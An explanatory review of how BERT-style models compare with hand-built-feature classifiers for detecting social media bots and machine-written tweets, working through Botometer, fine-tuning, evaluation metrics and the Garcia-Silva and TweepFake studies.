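# Detecting bots and propaganda from text with BERT-style models: reported gains over feature-based classifiers and when they hold

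## Bots, hand-built features and BERT-style classifiers

Social bot detection is the task of deciding whether a person or a piece of software runs a social media account. Propaganda detection, a related task, is deciding whether a text or an account pushes a political message by manipulative means. Researchers mostly approach both with classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new ones. Through the 2010s, the usual bot classifier used features that researchers had picked by hand, such as the age of the account or the number of hashtags per post. In 2018 a team at Google published BERT, a neural network already trained on text from books and Wikipedia, and researchers began to train it further on posts from bots and humans. Many of their papers report that it beats the older classifiers.

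How much such a result means depends partly on the classifier BERT was compared with. Some used the same posts as BERT, while others used only follower counts and posting times. It also depends on where the test accounts came from, because a detector that does well on accounts collected alongside its training data can do much worse on accounts from another year or country.

### What counts as a bot

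*Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), a tutorial for the best-known bot detector, describes social bots as social media accounts "controlled in part by software" that can post and interact with other accounts. This definition includes both partly and fully automated accounts. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (Ferrara, 2022) uses a stricter definition, counting only accounts that software controls "predominantly or completely".

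Many real accounts fall between the two definitions. In *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) ask how to classify a person who schedules tweets in advance, or a broadcaster like the BBC, whose account may tweet automatically with occasional human checks. They found no agreed threshold of automation for settling such cases, and *Exploring social bots* (2024) still described the threshold as hard to set.

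Automation describes how an account operates. It is easy to confuse with two other properties, machine-written text and propaganda, and each of the three turns up without the others. Reddit has thousands of bots that spread no propaganda at all. Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, collected 3,389 of them and found moderators, utilities and bots devoted to gaming or programming. (Their method favours long-lived, helpful bots, as they admit, so covert ones are probably missing.)

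A bot doesn't have to generate its own text. Gorwa and Guilbeault describe typical social bots as scripts that post preset messages or copy other users' posts. Because humans wrote that text, a detector that uses only text can't identify these bots by looking for machine-generated prose. It has to rely on what the bot posts and how often it repeats itself.

Machine-written text can appear on an account run by a person, who can paste it in by hand. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, ran a detector of machine-written text over about nine million longer Reddit comments from 2022 to 2024. The share flagged peaked at 8.46% in a forum for teenagers in February 2023. The detector scored each comment by its wording, so the results don't show whether software ran the accounts.

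Propaganda can also come from accounts run by people. Russia's Internet Research Agency allegedly housed hundreds of paid bloggers who posted under invented names. Gorwa and Guilbeault point out that journalists often called the result "Russian bots". *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) compared how closely accounts acted together with how automated they looked, and found almost no correlation.

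A survey, *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), found that a bot score is the most common proxy for inauthenticity, but warned that a paid troll can score low and an honest automated account can score high. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) still uses a bot score, from 1 to 5, to sort accounts that endorsed cancer misinformation into bots and humans. Earlier studies used cut-offs from 2.5 to 4, so it repeats the analysis at every tenth of a point in that range.

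### Detectors built on features

That score comes from Botometer, which a group at Indiana University launched in 2014 under the name BotOrNot. It is the standard example of a feature-based classifier, a model that learns from quantities that researchers chose and computed with hand-written rules. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) describes how it worked. For each Twitter account, the system fetched up to 200 recent tweets and up to 100 tweets that mentioned the account, then computed 1,150 numbers, or features, from them. The total is so high partly because many quantities vary from tweet to tweet, so the system stored several statistics for them. The number of words in a tweet, for instance, produced eight features, including the minimum, mean and skewness.

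Varol and colleagues then fed the numbers into a random forest, a collection of 100 decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the features, such as whether the account is less than 60 days old, that ends in "bot" or "human". The trees differ because each is built from a different random sample of the training data. If 70 trees end in "bot", the account scores 0.7.

A Botometer score of 0.7 means that 70% of the trees in its random forest classified the account as a bot, as Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023) explain in *Social Bots*. Users regularly misread it as a 70% chance that the account is a bot. Calculating that probability also requires an estimate of how common bots are, and later versions reported the probability separately. The fourth version also replaced the single forest with several, one for each kind of bot in the training data and one for humans.

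Botometer's features fall into six classes, and they draw on two quite different kinds of evidence.

| Class | Examples | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Content and language | words per tweet, share of verbs and nouns, entropy of the words | text |
| Sentiment | happiness scores of the words, emoticons | text |
| User profile | account age, digits in the screen name, default picture, follower count | account |
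| Friends | ages and follower counts of the accounts it interacts with | account |
| Network | density of the retweet and mention networks around it | account |
| Timing | gaps between successive tweets | account |

Text features are hand-chosen quantities computed from the wording, while account features come from the profile and behaviour. If BERT beats a random forest that used only text features, the gain comes from the method, because both models had the same evidence. If the forest used only account features, both the method and the evidence differ, so the gain can't be credited to either alone. Botometer used both kinds of features, which makes it a strong baseline for a model that uses only tweets, but also makes it hard to tell why one model did better than the other.

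In *BotArtist*, Shevtsov, Antonakaki and colleagues (2023) built a detector that uses only profile features, such as followers divided by account age. They argue that text features become unstable when the topic or period changes, and that a bot can evade a text-based detector by reposting what genuine users wrote. Botometer's text features were also designed for English and were meaningless in other languages, so Botometer also provided a score that left them out. Account features still separate bots from humans in the data used for *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026), where bots have newer accounts, smaller networks and emptier profiles.

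But account features depend on what the platform hands over. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and Botometer has become an archive. According to OSoMe's *Botometer X Python API*, the software notice from the Indiana group, it now relies on scores calculated from data collected before June 2023. A text-based detector needs only the posts, which is a practical argument for it even where it is no more accurate. (Graph-based detectors, neural networks that also use who follows or interacts with whom, need the most data of all.)

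### Recurrent networks

Between random forests and BERT, researchers used neural networks that read a post word by word. *Twitter Bot Detection Using Bidirectional Long Short-term Memory Neural Networks* (Wei and Nguyen, 2020) does this without hand-made features. It first turns each word into a word embedding, a list of 200 numbers learned from two billion tweets so that similar words get similar lists. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads the embeddings in order and updates a running memory c at each word t by c_t = f_t·c_{t−1} + i_t·tanh(U·x_t + W·h_{t−1}), where x_t is the new word's embedding, h_{t−1} is the network's previous output, and f_t and i_t are learned gates that set how much old memory to keep and how much new material to add. A bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, runs one such network forwards and another backwards and joins the results, so that each word has context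 from both sides. The weakness of this approach is that the network starts training with little information about language. A word has the same embedding in every sentence, all words outside the vocabulary share a single embedding, and the network has to learn how words combine from the labelled tweets alone.

### Fine-tuning, step by step

BERT learns how words combine before it is trained for a specific task. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, mainly by selecting 15% of the tokens, hiding most of those, and having the model predict the originals from the context on both sides. BERT is a transformer encoder, a stack of layers in which the vector for each token draws on the vectors of all the others. The smaller version has 12 layers and 110 million weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning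 means training all or most of those weights further on labelled examples of a new task.

BERT first splits a post into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces. In *Understanding Transformers for Bot Detection in Twitter*, Garcia-Silva, Berrio and Gomez-Perez (2021) give the example of a tweet that congratulates @LeoDiCaprio on his #Oscars. "Congratulations" remains one token, but the name splits into @, leo, dic, ap and rio, the hashtag into #, oscar and s, and the link at the end into more than a dozen fragments. Tweets are split up like this far more than edited prose is.

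A special classification marker precedes the tokens. Its vector passes through all 12 layers, as the token vectors do, and takes in information from the rest of the post. The output at the marker's position is h, a list of 768 numbers that represents the whole post.

The only new part is a small matrix W with one row per class. For bot against human that is two rows of 768, or 1,536 new weights on top of 110 million. Multiplying W by h gives one raw score z for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

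p(bot | h) = softmax(Wh)_bot = exp(z_bot) / (exp(z_bot) + exp(z_human))

With raw scores of 2.0 for bot and 0.5 for human, p(bot) is about 0.82. The standard measure of error in training is the cross-entropy loss, −log p(correct class). The loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20, if a bot wrote the post, and −log 0.18, or about 1.70, if a human did. Confident mistakes therefore produce a much larger loss than hesitant ones.

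The last step corrects the weights. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. The training procedure then moves every weight, both the new ones in W and the 110 million pretrained ones, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Devlin and colleagues went through the training data three times in batches of 32, with learning rates (step sizes) between 0.00002 and 0.00005. The steps have to be small or the model loses what it learned in pretraining. Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019) tried a rate of 0.0004 in *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?*, and training failed. The recipe has hardly changed since, as the description in *PLEX* (2025) shows, and it works the same way for the related models RoBERTa (pretrained for longer), DistilBERT (smaller), and mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa (both multilingual).

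### Frozen embeddings

Researchers can also use BERT with less compute by leaving all its weights unchanged, running each post through it once, and training only a small classifier on the output vectors, which are called frozen embeddings. Papers sometimes describe both methods as "using BERT", but a result for one does not establish a result for the other. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a practical handbook, makes this a rule of reporting.

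Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the marker's vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning, so a study that freezes BERT and uses that vector puts it at a disadvantage. With better vectors, freezing BERT can lower the score only slightly. For finding names in text, they got an F1 (a score explained below) of 96.1 by joining the token vectors of the last four layers, against 96.4 for full fine-tuning, although a BiLSTM on top of those vectors contributed to the 96.1.

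On unfamiliar data, a fine-tuned model may do worse than a simpler classifier. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) reports that when training and test data matched, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and a linear classifier on frozen features averaged 82.9%. When the data did not match, fine-tuning fell to 59.3% and the linear classifier to 66.2%. These were image models, so the numbers can't be carried over to tweets, but they are a reason to be suspicious of any fine-tuned detector tested only on data from the same collection as its training data.

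### From posts to accounts

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, which is enough for a tweet but far too few for an account's history. Many studies therefore do post-level detection, which classifies one message, even when their labels describe accounts. Garcia-Silva and colleagues, for example, gave every tweet the label of the account that posted it. Account-level detection also needs a rule that combines the posts.

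The simplest rules combine the model's scores for individual posts. Suppose five posts from one account get bot probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Their mean is 0.58, so averaging classifies the account as a bot at a threshold of 0.5. A majority vote classifies it as human, since only two posts exceed the threshold. The rule changes the result even though the model is the same, so it is part of the detector and a paper should state it.

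Another option is to combine the vectors before classifying. Sun, Qiu and colleagues did this with long film reviews, split into pieces short enough for BERT. The error rate was 5.89% when they averaged the pieces' vectors, 5.71% when they took the largest value in each position, and 5.49% when the model learned how much weight to give each piece. Using only the beginning and end of each review did slightly better, at 5.42%. An account's posts are less closely connected than the parts of a review, so the choice of method may well matter more for bot detection.

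### Where labels come from

All these methods learn from labels, and nobody can look up the true answer for most accounts. The label source, the way in which researchers decided what was a bot or propaganda, varies widely:

- Annotators look at the profile and the posts and make a judgement.
- Researchers set up decoy accounts, known as honeypots, and label the accounts that take the bait as bots.
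- Researchers buy fake followers from a vendor.
- The account's owner declares that it is a bot.
- Celebrities and politicians serve as known humans.
- Accounts that act in suspicious unison count as bots.
- Users vote, as on Reddit, where Sun, Gaskin and colleagues required at least ten votes of "good bot" or "bad bot".
- Researchers know which program or person produced the text.
- An article inherits the label of the outlet that published it.
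- The platform's decision to suspend an account stands in for a verdict.
- An existing classifier supplies a score, and a threshold turns it into a label.

Botometer's fourth version was trained on 14 datasets with a mixture of these origins. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) objects that the samples rest on "vastly different ideas" of what a bot is, and doubts that they can produce a useful tool. Yang, Ferrara and Menczer grant that the datasets may conflict and that no objective definition exists, but reply that the data still contain many typical bots, enough to build a tool that works in practice. That seems fair for typical bots, but it doesn't answer the objection for ambiguous accounts.

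### Reading the scores

Take an invented test with 100 accounts, 20 of them bots, and a detector that flags 25.

| | Flagged as bot | Passed as human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really a bot | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Really human | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is 85%, compared with 80% for a detector that calls every account human. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots, here 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of bots that the detector catches, here 15 of 20, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67, and it is low if either of them is low. The F1 for the human class, calculated the same way, is 0.90. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the two classes, here 0.78, so the rarer class counts as much as the common one. The detector that calls every account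 human would have a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

Precision also depends on the share of accounts that are bots. Varol and colleagues estimated that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. If the share in the example were 10% instead of 20%, and the detector flagged the same proportions of bots and humans as before, its precision would drop from 0.60 to 0.40. Precision measured on a test set that is half bots can therefore overstate how precise a detector would be on Twitter.

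AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on the proportion of bots to humans or on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen bot higher than a randomly chosen human, so random guessing gives 0.5. If two bots score 0.9 and 0.4 and three humans score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the bot scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUC is 0.83.

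Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement: κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). In the table, the detector and the truth agree on 85% of accounts. Chance alone would give 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 65%, so kappa is 0.20 / 0.35, or 0.57. Researchers mostly use kappa to check how well annotators agree with one another. Varol and colleagues' annotators agreed 75% of the time, a kappa of only 0.41. In the dataset that Garcia-Silva and colleagues used, annotators agreed 89% of the time, a kappa of 0.77.

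None of these measures corrects for an easy test. An in-domain test uses data collected in the same way as the training data, while an out-of-domain test uses data from another source, period, platform or language. Varol and colleagues trained a random forest on part of an older honeypot collection and got an in-domain AUC of 0.95 on the rest. The same model's AUC fell to 0.85 out of domain, on newer accounts that their annotators had labelled. When they trained and tested on a mixture of the two collections, which is again an in-domain test, the AUC was 0.94.

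## Single tweets from hand-labelled accounts: BERT against a word-based classifier

In 2021, Garcia-Silva and colleagues tested how well a model can spot a bot from one tweet, without the account's profile, posting history or network. They trained on 500,000 tweets and tested on another 100,000. A linear support vector machine (SVM), which classifies a tweet by its words, reached an F1 of 0.803. BERT scored between 0.839 and 0.844, and GPT-2, a pretrained model from OpenAI, scored up to 0.863.

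These models are long out of date, but the comparison is still useful because the SVM and BERT used nearly the same information. BERT's lead of about 0.04 might be smaller on accounts that neither model was trained on.

### The accounts

The accounts and their labels come from a project at Cambridge that Gilani, Kochmar and Crowcroft describe in *Classification of Twitter Accounts into Automated Agents and Human Users*. They recorded Twitter's public stream in April 2016, without selecting by topic or language, and drew accounts from four popularity bands.

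| Followers | Accounts | Tweets | Kappa between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million or more | 50 | 150,336 | 0.85 |
| about 1 million | 746 | 303,517 | 0.60 |
| about 100,000 | 1,447 | 230,577 | 0.46 |
| about 1,000 | 1,293 | 37,679 | 0.80 |

The collection is far from a representative sample of Twitter. Accounts with about 1,000 followers made up 94% of the accounts that fitted one of the follower bands, but they supply only 5% of the collection's tweets. The 50 most popular accounts supply 21%. Garcia-Silva and colleagues took their training tweets from 1,208 human and 722 bot accounts, a little over half of the collection's accounts.

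The bots are also an unusual group. A companion report by Gilani, Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2017), *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter*, defines a bot as any account that "consistently involves automation", and its examples include CNN, BBC World and National Geographic. A model could therefore score well by learning to tell a newsroom from a person, which is a different task from finding a covert political bot. Botometer agreed with the human annotators on only 48% of the accounts. Gilani and colleagues took this as a failure of the tool, but it may reflect different definitions of "bot".

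Four annotators judged each account independently, and the majority decided its label. Accounts with a two-two split were excluded, which removed some of the hardest cases. Besides the tweets, the annotators could see how often the account posted, its ratio of followers to friends, and which apps it posted from. A model given only the tweet has none of this account information, even though some of it, such as the use of a scheduling service, immediately shows that an account is automated.

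The 89% agreement and kappa of 0.77 reported for this dataset overstate how reliable the labels are, because both figures compare each annotator with a final label that the annotator helped decide. Between one annotator and another, kappa averages about 0.68 over the four bands of accounts. That average gives the 50 celebrity accounts as much weight as the 1,447 accounts with about 100,000 followers. Kappa for the 1,447 accounts was 0.46, not much higher than the 0.41 that Varol and colleagues got from their annotators. The annotators reported that some accounts in this band seemed to have switched from automated to human use, or the reverse.

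### One label for hundreds of tweets

Researchers often take a shortcut and give each tweet its account's label. *Deep Neural Networks for Bot Detection* (2018) defends this because it turns a pool of users that provides about 8,000 labelled accounts into nearly 12 million labelled tweets, and neural networks need that many examples. But tweets from one account resemble one another, so a model learns much less about bots in general from 300 tweets by one newsroom than from 300 tweets by 300 bots.

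Inherited labels are also flawed because they can differ between identical tweets. "Happy New Year!" counts as a bot tweet when a television channel's account posts it and as a human tweet when a viewer does. A classifier that uses only the text can't get both right. If a share q of the tweets with a given wording come from bots, the best possible accuracy on that wording is the larger of q and 1 − q, which is 50% when bots and humans use it equally often.

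Retweets have the same problem, since they carry someone else's words. Outside the most popular band, Gilani and colleagues counted one retweet for every 13 original tweets from bots, so roughly 7% of what those bots posted was text that another account had written. (Datasets in which researchers know what produced each tweet avoid the problem, and pooling an account's posts softens it.)

With labels like these, no text-based model could come close to an F1 of 1. The highest achievable F1 is unknown, so it is hard to say whether a lead of 0.04 is a small part of the possible improvement or most of it.

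### What the SVM and the neural networks scored

A linear SVM gives each word j in its vocabulary a weight w_j. It scores a tweet by adding up the weights of the words that occur in it:

score = b + Σ w_j·x_j

Here x_j measures how strongly word j features in the tweet, b is a constant, and a positive score means "bot". Training picks weights that separate the two classes by as wide a margin as possible. The model uses word order only within any phrases that researchers add to its vocabulary, and it cannot use words that are missing from the training tweets.

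An earlier paper by the same group casts doubt on the idea that BERT wins because it reads words in context. *An Empirical study on Pre-trained Embeddings and Language Models for Bot Detection* (Garcia-Silva, Berrio and Gomez-Perez, 2019) used 500,000 tweets from the same 1,930 accounts to compare fine-tuned models with two kinds of network that also read words in sequence: a BiLSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters along the text and responds to short runs of words.

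They spent most of their effort on the word embeddings. A CNN with random, fixed embeddings scored 0.752. Embeddings learned from 27 billion tokens of Twitter text raised the score only to 0.759, and embeddings learned from Urban Dictionary, a website of slang definitions, lowered it to 0.708. Replacing links, mentions, hashtags and numbers with generic tags helped every CNN they tried it on. Letting the network adjust its embeddings during training, on text with those tags, helped more, raising the score to 0.795. Adding ELMo, an older pretrained model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence, brought the CNN's score to 0.807.

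| Model (2019) | F1, original text | F1, links, mentions and hashtags replaced by tags |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, fixed web embeddings | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| CNN, adjustable embeddings and ELMo | not reported | 0.807 |
| BiLSTM, adjustable embeddings and ELMo | not reported | 0.807 |
| ULMFiT (pretrained LSTM, fine-tuned) | 0.761 | 0.812 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.839 | 0.821 |
| GPT, fine-tuned | 0.853 | 0.823 |

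The best BiLSTM scored 0.807, about the same as the 2021 SVM's 0.803, although the two papers tested on different samples of tweets. Reading words in order seems to have helped very little when the network had to learn from the labelled tweets how words combine. The improvement came with full fine-tuning of a pretrained transformer.

BERT leads the BiLSTM by 0.031 when each model gets the version of the tweets that suits it, but by only 0.013 when both get the version with tags.

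The F1 scores may also not be comparable across models. For a single class, F1 always lies between precision and recall, as BERT's does (0.839, between 0.821 and 0.857). But GPT's F1 of 0.853 is below both its precision (0.857) and its recall (0.855), so it must be an average of several scores, most likely over the two classes. The BiLSTM's F1 shows the same pattern. If BERT's figure covers only the bot class, its average over both classes is about 0.86, higher than GPT's. If it covers only the human class, the average is about 0.82. BERT beats the BiLSTM on the original text in both cases, by roughly 0.05 or 0.02, but it is unclear whether BERT or GPT did better. The lowest BERT score in the 2021 paper is also 0.839, so that paper may have the same problem.

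### Why GPT-2 might beat BERT

Garcia-Silva and colleagues treated the ranking as real and found it surprising, because BERT generally beat GPT and GPT-2 on standard tests of language understanding. The models differ mainly in how they are trained. The GPT models process text from left to right and predict the next token, whereas BERT uses the context on both sides. The training text can't fully explain the ranking, because GPT still scored higher than BERT in 2019 despite being trained only on books, which resemble tweets even less than BERT's mixture of books and Wikipedia does.

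One possible cause was the vocabulary. BERT and GPT-2 split hashtags, links and user names by different rules, and a model that can't detect where a hashtag begins and ends might miss a useful clue. Garcia-Silva and colleagues therefore tested how well each model could identify hashtags, links and mentions in a tweet. They also trained a separate classifier on the output of each layer to find where in the network the useful information appears. If a classifier on layer 5 does much better than one on layer 4, for example, then layer 5 has added something that helps separate bots from humans.

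They then looked for grammatical information in the models' vectors before and after fine-tuning. BERT's had lost some information about syntax, while the generative models' had kept it. This fits the idea that fine-tuning on short, broken-up text damages BERT more than the generative models, but it is only a correlation. To show that the loss lowers BERT's accuracy, someone would have to prevent it and see the score rise. It also isn't obvious that grammar distinguishes a newsroom's tweets from a person's.

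In the 2019 experiment, replacing hashtags, links and mentions with tags lowered GPT's score by 0.030 and BERT's by 0.018, narrowing GPT's lead from 0.015 to 0.002. If that lead is real at all, a simpler explanation seems to be that most of it came from the particular hashtags, names and links in the tweets.

### The same authors in training and test

Particular hashtags and names could also let a model recognise an author. Suppose a local radio station's account is labelled a bot and ends every tweet with the hashtag of its breakfast show. If its 300 tweets are split at random, 250 for training and 50 for testing, the model learns that this hashtag means "bot" and gets all 50 test tweets right. But it has only learned to recognise this station, which doesn't help it classify tweets from any other.

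The measured accuracy is a mixture:

accuracy = s·a_seen + (1 − s)·a_new

where s is the share of test tweets whose authors also appear in the training data, a_seen is the accuracy on those tweets, and a_new is the accuracy on tweets by new authors. The bots in the training data average 305 tweets each and the humans 231, so after a random division of tweets nearly every author would be on both sides. Then s is close to 1, and the result says almost nothing about a_new, which is what anyone who wants to find new bots needs to know.

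Neither paper says whether the researchers kept tweets from the same account out of both the training and test sets, and neither do the notes published with the 2019 code on the group's GitHub account, expertailab. In the 2021 study, humans wrote 55.9% of the training tweets and 55.7% of the test tweets. A random draw of 100,000 tweets from one pool would typically produce a match that close. Drawing a few hundred separate accounts instead, some with thousands of tweets and some with a handful, would usually produce a gap of several percentage points. The match therefore suggests that the two sets share accounts, though the researchers could also have balanced them on purpose.

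Shared authors would raise the SVM's score as well, since it can give a large weight to a station's hashtag. BERT can probably exploit them in more ways, because its input also includes punctuation, word order and fragments of names. The overlap could therefore inflate the gap between the two models as well as both scores. The experiment with tags gives a rough idea of how much BERT relied on such clues. Its score fell by only 0.018 without them, so they can't account for most of its performance. However, the tags leave an author's phrasing and favourite topics untouched. Hashtags and links are also legitimate evidence, since bots in this collection used 0.47 hashtags per tweet against 0.29 for humans, and 0.83 links against 0.58.

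### Whether the SVM got a fair chance

Before training the SVM, Garcia-Silva and colleagues lemmatised the tweets, which reduces "posting" and "posted" to "post", and removed stopwords, very common words such as "the", "I" and "my". Both steps are standard for sorting texts by topic, but they may make it harder to tell a person from a newsroom, since people often write "I" and "my" and headlines rarely include them. BERT needs no such preparation and could use those words. Part of its advantage may therefore come from information that the researchers removed from the SVM's input. Training an SVM on the unprocessed text would have shown whether it did.

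Preparation of this kind can greatly narrow BERT's lead. Gani and Chalaguine (2022), in *Feature Engineering vs BERT on Twitter Data*, compared BERT with carefully tuned word-based classifiers on three other tasks. One task was sorting climate change tweets by stance. A simple classifier on the raw words had a weighted F1 (an average in which larger classes count for more) of 0.64. The score rose to 0.78 after they kept the stopwords, added pairs of adjacent words, dropped rare words, switched to logistic regression and tuned its settings. BERT scored 0.80, which is 0.16 above the simple classifier but only 0.02 above the tuned one.

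Even after tuning, the word-based classifier trailed BERT on some tasks. On the sentiment of tweets about the coronavirus, BERT led by 0.91 to 0.81 with three classes and by 0.79 to 0.62 with five. On recognising tweets about real disasters, its accuracy was 0.84 against 0.80. BERT also helped most where examples were scarce. Only 9% of the climate tweets denied man-made climate change, and on those its F1 was 0.67 against 0.58, so its lead on the climate tweets is 0.05 in macro-F1 instead of 0.02.

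BERT's lead of about 0.04 in bot detection is towards the lower end of this range. None of these three tasks is bot detection, but they make it believable that BERT could beat a decent word-based classifier by that much. They also show that a weak baseline alone could produce such a lead.

### Account features on the same accounts

Gilani and colleagues had already classified these accounts with a random forest that used 21 features, nearly all of them about the account, such as the rate of posting, replies, retweets received and the type of app. The forest classified 86.4% of accounts correctly, with an F1 of 0.836 for the bots.

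The forest's score is close to BERT's, but the two measure different things. The forest classified each account once, from a month of behaviour, while BERT classified single tweets, so an account with 3,000 tweets could count 3,000 times. The forest's test was harder in one respect, because every account in it was new to the model. But the annotators had looked at the posting rate, the follower ratio and the apps when they labelled the accounts, which gave the forest an advantage because it was partly reconstructing their criteria.

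Gilani and colleagues also trained the forest on three popularity bands and tested it on the fourth. Leaving the most popular accounts out of training lowered accuracy on them from 100% to 90%, and leaving out any other band lowered accuracy on that band by four or five points. Garcia-Silva and colleagues report no such test for BERT.

*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023) later tested how well very simple rules work on popular bot datasets, including these accounts. A decision tree with at most three yes-or-no questions classified 77% of the Gilani accounts correctly, nine points below the best published result. On most of the other datasets, a tree of this kind came within five points of the best result, so the Gilani accounts are among the harder ones to classify with a simple rule.

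## Machine-generated tweets of known origin: the TweepFake comparison

Annotators often disagree about whether an account is a bot, but some owners settle the question by saying that a program writes the tweets. In *TweepFake*, Fagni, Falchi and colleagues (2021) found 23 such bots, each imitating one or two of 17 real people. They collected 25,572 tweets, half from the bots and half from the people they imitated. A fine-tuned RoBERTa classified 89.6% of the test tweets correctly, compared with 81.1% for the best classifier that used only word counts.

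The newest generator known to be in the collection is GPT-2, from 2019, so these scores don't show how well the detectors would handle newer generators. The comparison is still useful because the researchers tested thirteen detectors on the same tweets. These included an SVM on word counts, an SVM on frozen BERT vectors and a fine-tuned BERT, so we can estimate separately what pretraining and fine-tuning add.

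In TweepFake, "bot" means that software composed the text, which is a narrower meaning than in Garcia-Silva and colleagues' data. A newsroom's automatically posted headlines would therefore count as human-written.

### The bots and the people they imitate

Fagni and colleagues searched Twitter, GitHub and the wider web for terms such as "GPT-2" and "deepfake tweets". They kept accounts whose profile, linked page or code referred to automatic text generation, then selected those that mimicked a person.

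| Generator | Bots | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | 3,711 |
| Recurrent neural network (RNN) | 5 | 3,969 |
| RNN combined with a Markov chain | 2 | 2,235 |
| Markov chain | 1 | 1,030 |
| Other named methods | 3 | 266 |
| Unknown | 2 | 1,575 |

A Markov chain is the simplest of these. It picks each word at random from the words that followed the current one in its training text, favoring the more common ones. The result tends to make sense two words at a time but not over longer stretches. An RNN also keeps a memory of earlier words. GPT-2 can relate each word to all the words before it, so its text is usually the most coherent.

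The researchers sampled as many tweets from each person as they had collected from the bots imitating that person. This makes the test fairer than one in which bots and humans tweet about different topics. If someone tweets mostly about cycling, the bots imitating them do too, so the word "bicycle" is little help in identifying who wrote a tweet.

Labels of this kind are probably more reliable than annotators' guesses, since studies that Fagni and colleagues cite found that people recognise machine-written text only about 54% of the time. The labels still depend on the account owner's honesty. An owner could post only the program's best attempts, or write an occasional tweet by hand, without changing the label. The collection also contains no covert bots, because the researchers looked for accounts that advertised their technology.

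### Four families of detector

All thirteen detectors classified a single tweet from its text alone, without any account features. They fall into four families:

- **Bag of words.** Each tweet becomes a list of word weights, higher for words that are frequent in the tweet and rare in the collection. Logistic regression, a random forest or an SVM then classifies the list, which contains no information about word order.
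- **Frozen BERT vectors.** The same three classifiers work on BERT's vectors instead of word weights.
- **Character networks.** A CNN, a gated recurrent unit (GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM) or a combination of the two processes the tweet letter by letter, with no pretraining.
- **Fine-tuned transformers.** These are BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, a model related to BERT.

The table gives the best member of each family, along with fine-tuned BERT.

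| Detector | Accuracy | Machine tweets caught | Human tweets passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on bag of words | 0.811 | 0.869 | 0.754 |
| SVM on frozen BERT vectors | 0.842 | 0.867 | 0.818 |
| Character CNN | 0.851 | 0.908 | 0.794 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.882 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.896 | 0.902 | 0.890 |

The test set had about 2,560 tweets, so sampling error can easily move an accuracy by a percentage point. RoBERTa's lead over BERT is about 13 tweets and means little, as does the character CNN's lead over the SVM on frozen vectors. The eight-point gap between the bag of words and fine-tuned BERT is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

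The bag-of-words baseline was reasonably strong. Fagni and colleagues tuned its main settings on separate validation data and left the neural networks mostly at their defaults. However, they deleted every hashtag from the baseline's input and replaced links and user names with generic tags. RoBERTa apparently received the raw tweets, so a small part of its lead may come from hashtags and names. Adding pairs of adjacent words as features to the baseline, which helped Gani and Chalaguine's classifier, might also have narrowed the gap.

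### What pretraining adds and what fine-tuning adds

Replacing the bag of words with frozen, pretrained BERT vectors raised the SVM's accuracy by 3.1 points, from 0.811 to 0.842. Logistic regression gained the same amount, and the random forest gained 5.5 points. Fine-tuning BERT instead of freezing it raised accuracy from 0.842 to 0.891, a further 4.9 points, which is more than the SVM gained from the frozen vectors.

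A later result casts doubt on this division. In *Deepfake tweets automatic detection*, Frej, Kamiński and colleagues (2024) also trained an SVM on BERT vectors, apparently without fine-tuning BERT, and reached 0.876. Their figures are consistent with a test set containing the same number of tweets from each generator. If their SVM is used for the comparison, pretraining adds 6.5 points over the original bag of words, and fine-tuning BERT adds only another 1.5. They don't say which version of BERT they used or how they combined its vectors, so the reason for the improvement is unclear.

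In their own experiments, the SVM scored slightly higher than a fine-tuned DistilBERT (0.870) and within a point of their best fine-tuned model, an XLM-RoBERTa (0.884). The total gain of about eight points over word counts looks solid, but how much of it requires fine-tuning depends on how well the researchers use the frozen vectors.

The character CNN had no pretraining, yet it matched the SVM on frozen vectors in the original study. Its filters respond to runs of three to five characters, so it could pick up odd spellings, spacing and punctuation that a list of whole words misses. Fine-tuned RoBERTa leads the bag of words by 8.5 points but the character CNN by only 4.5, so nearly half of its advantage over the bag of words was available without pretraining.

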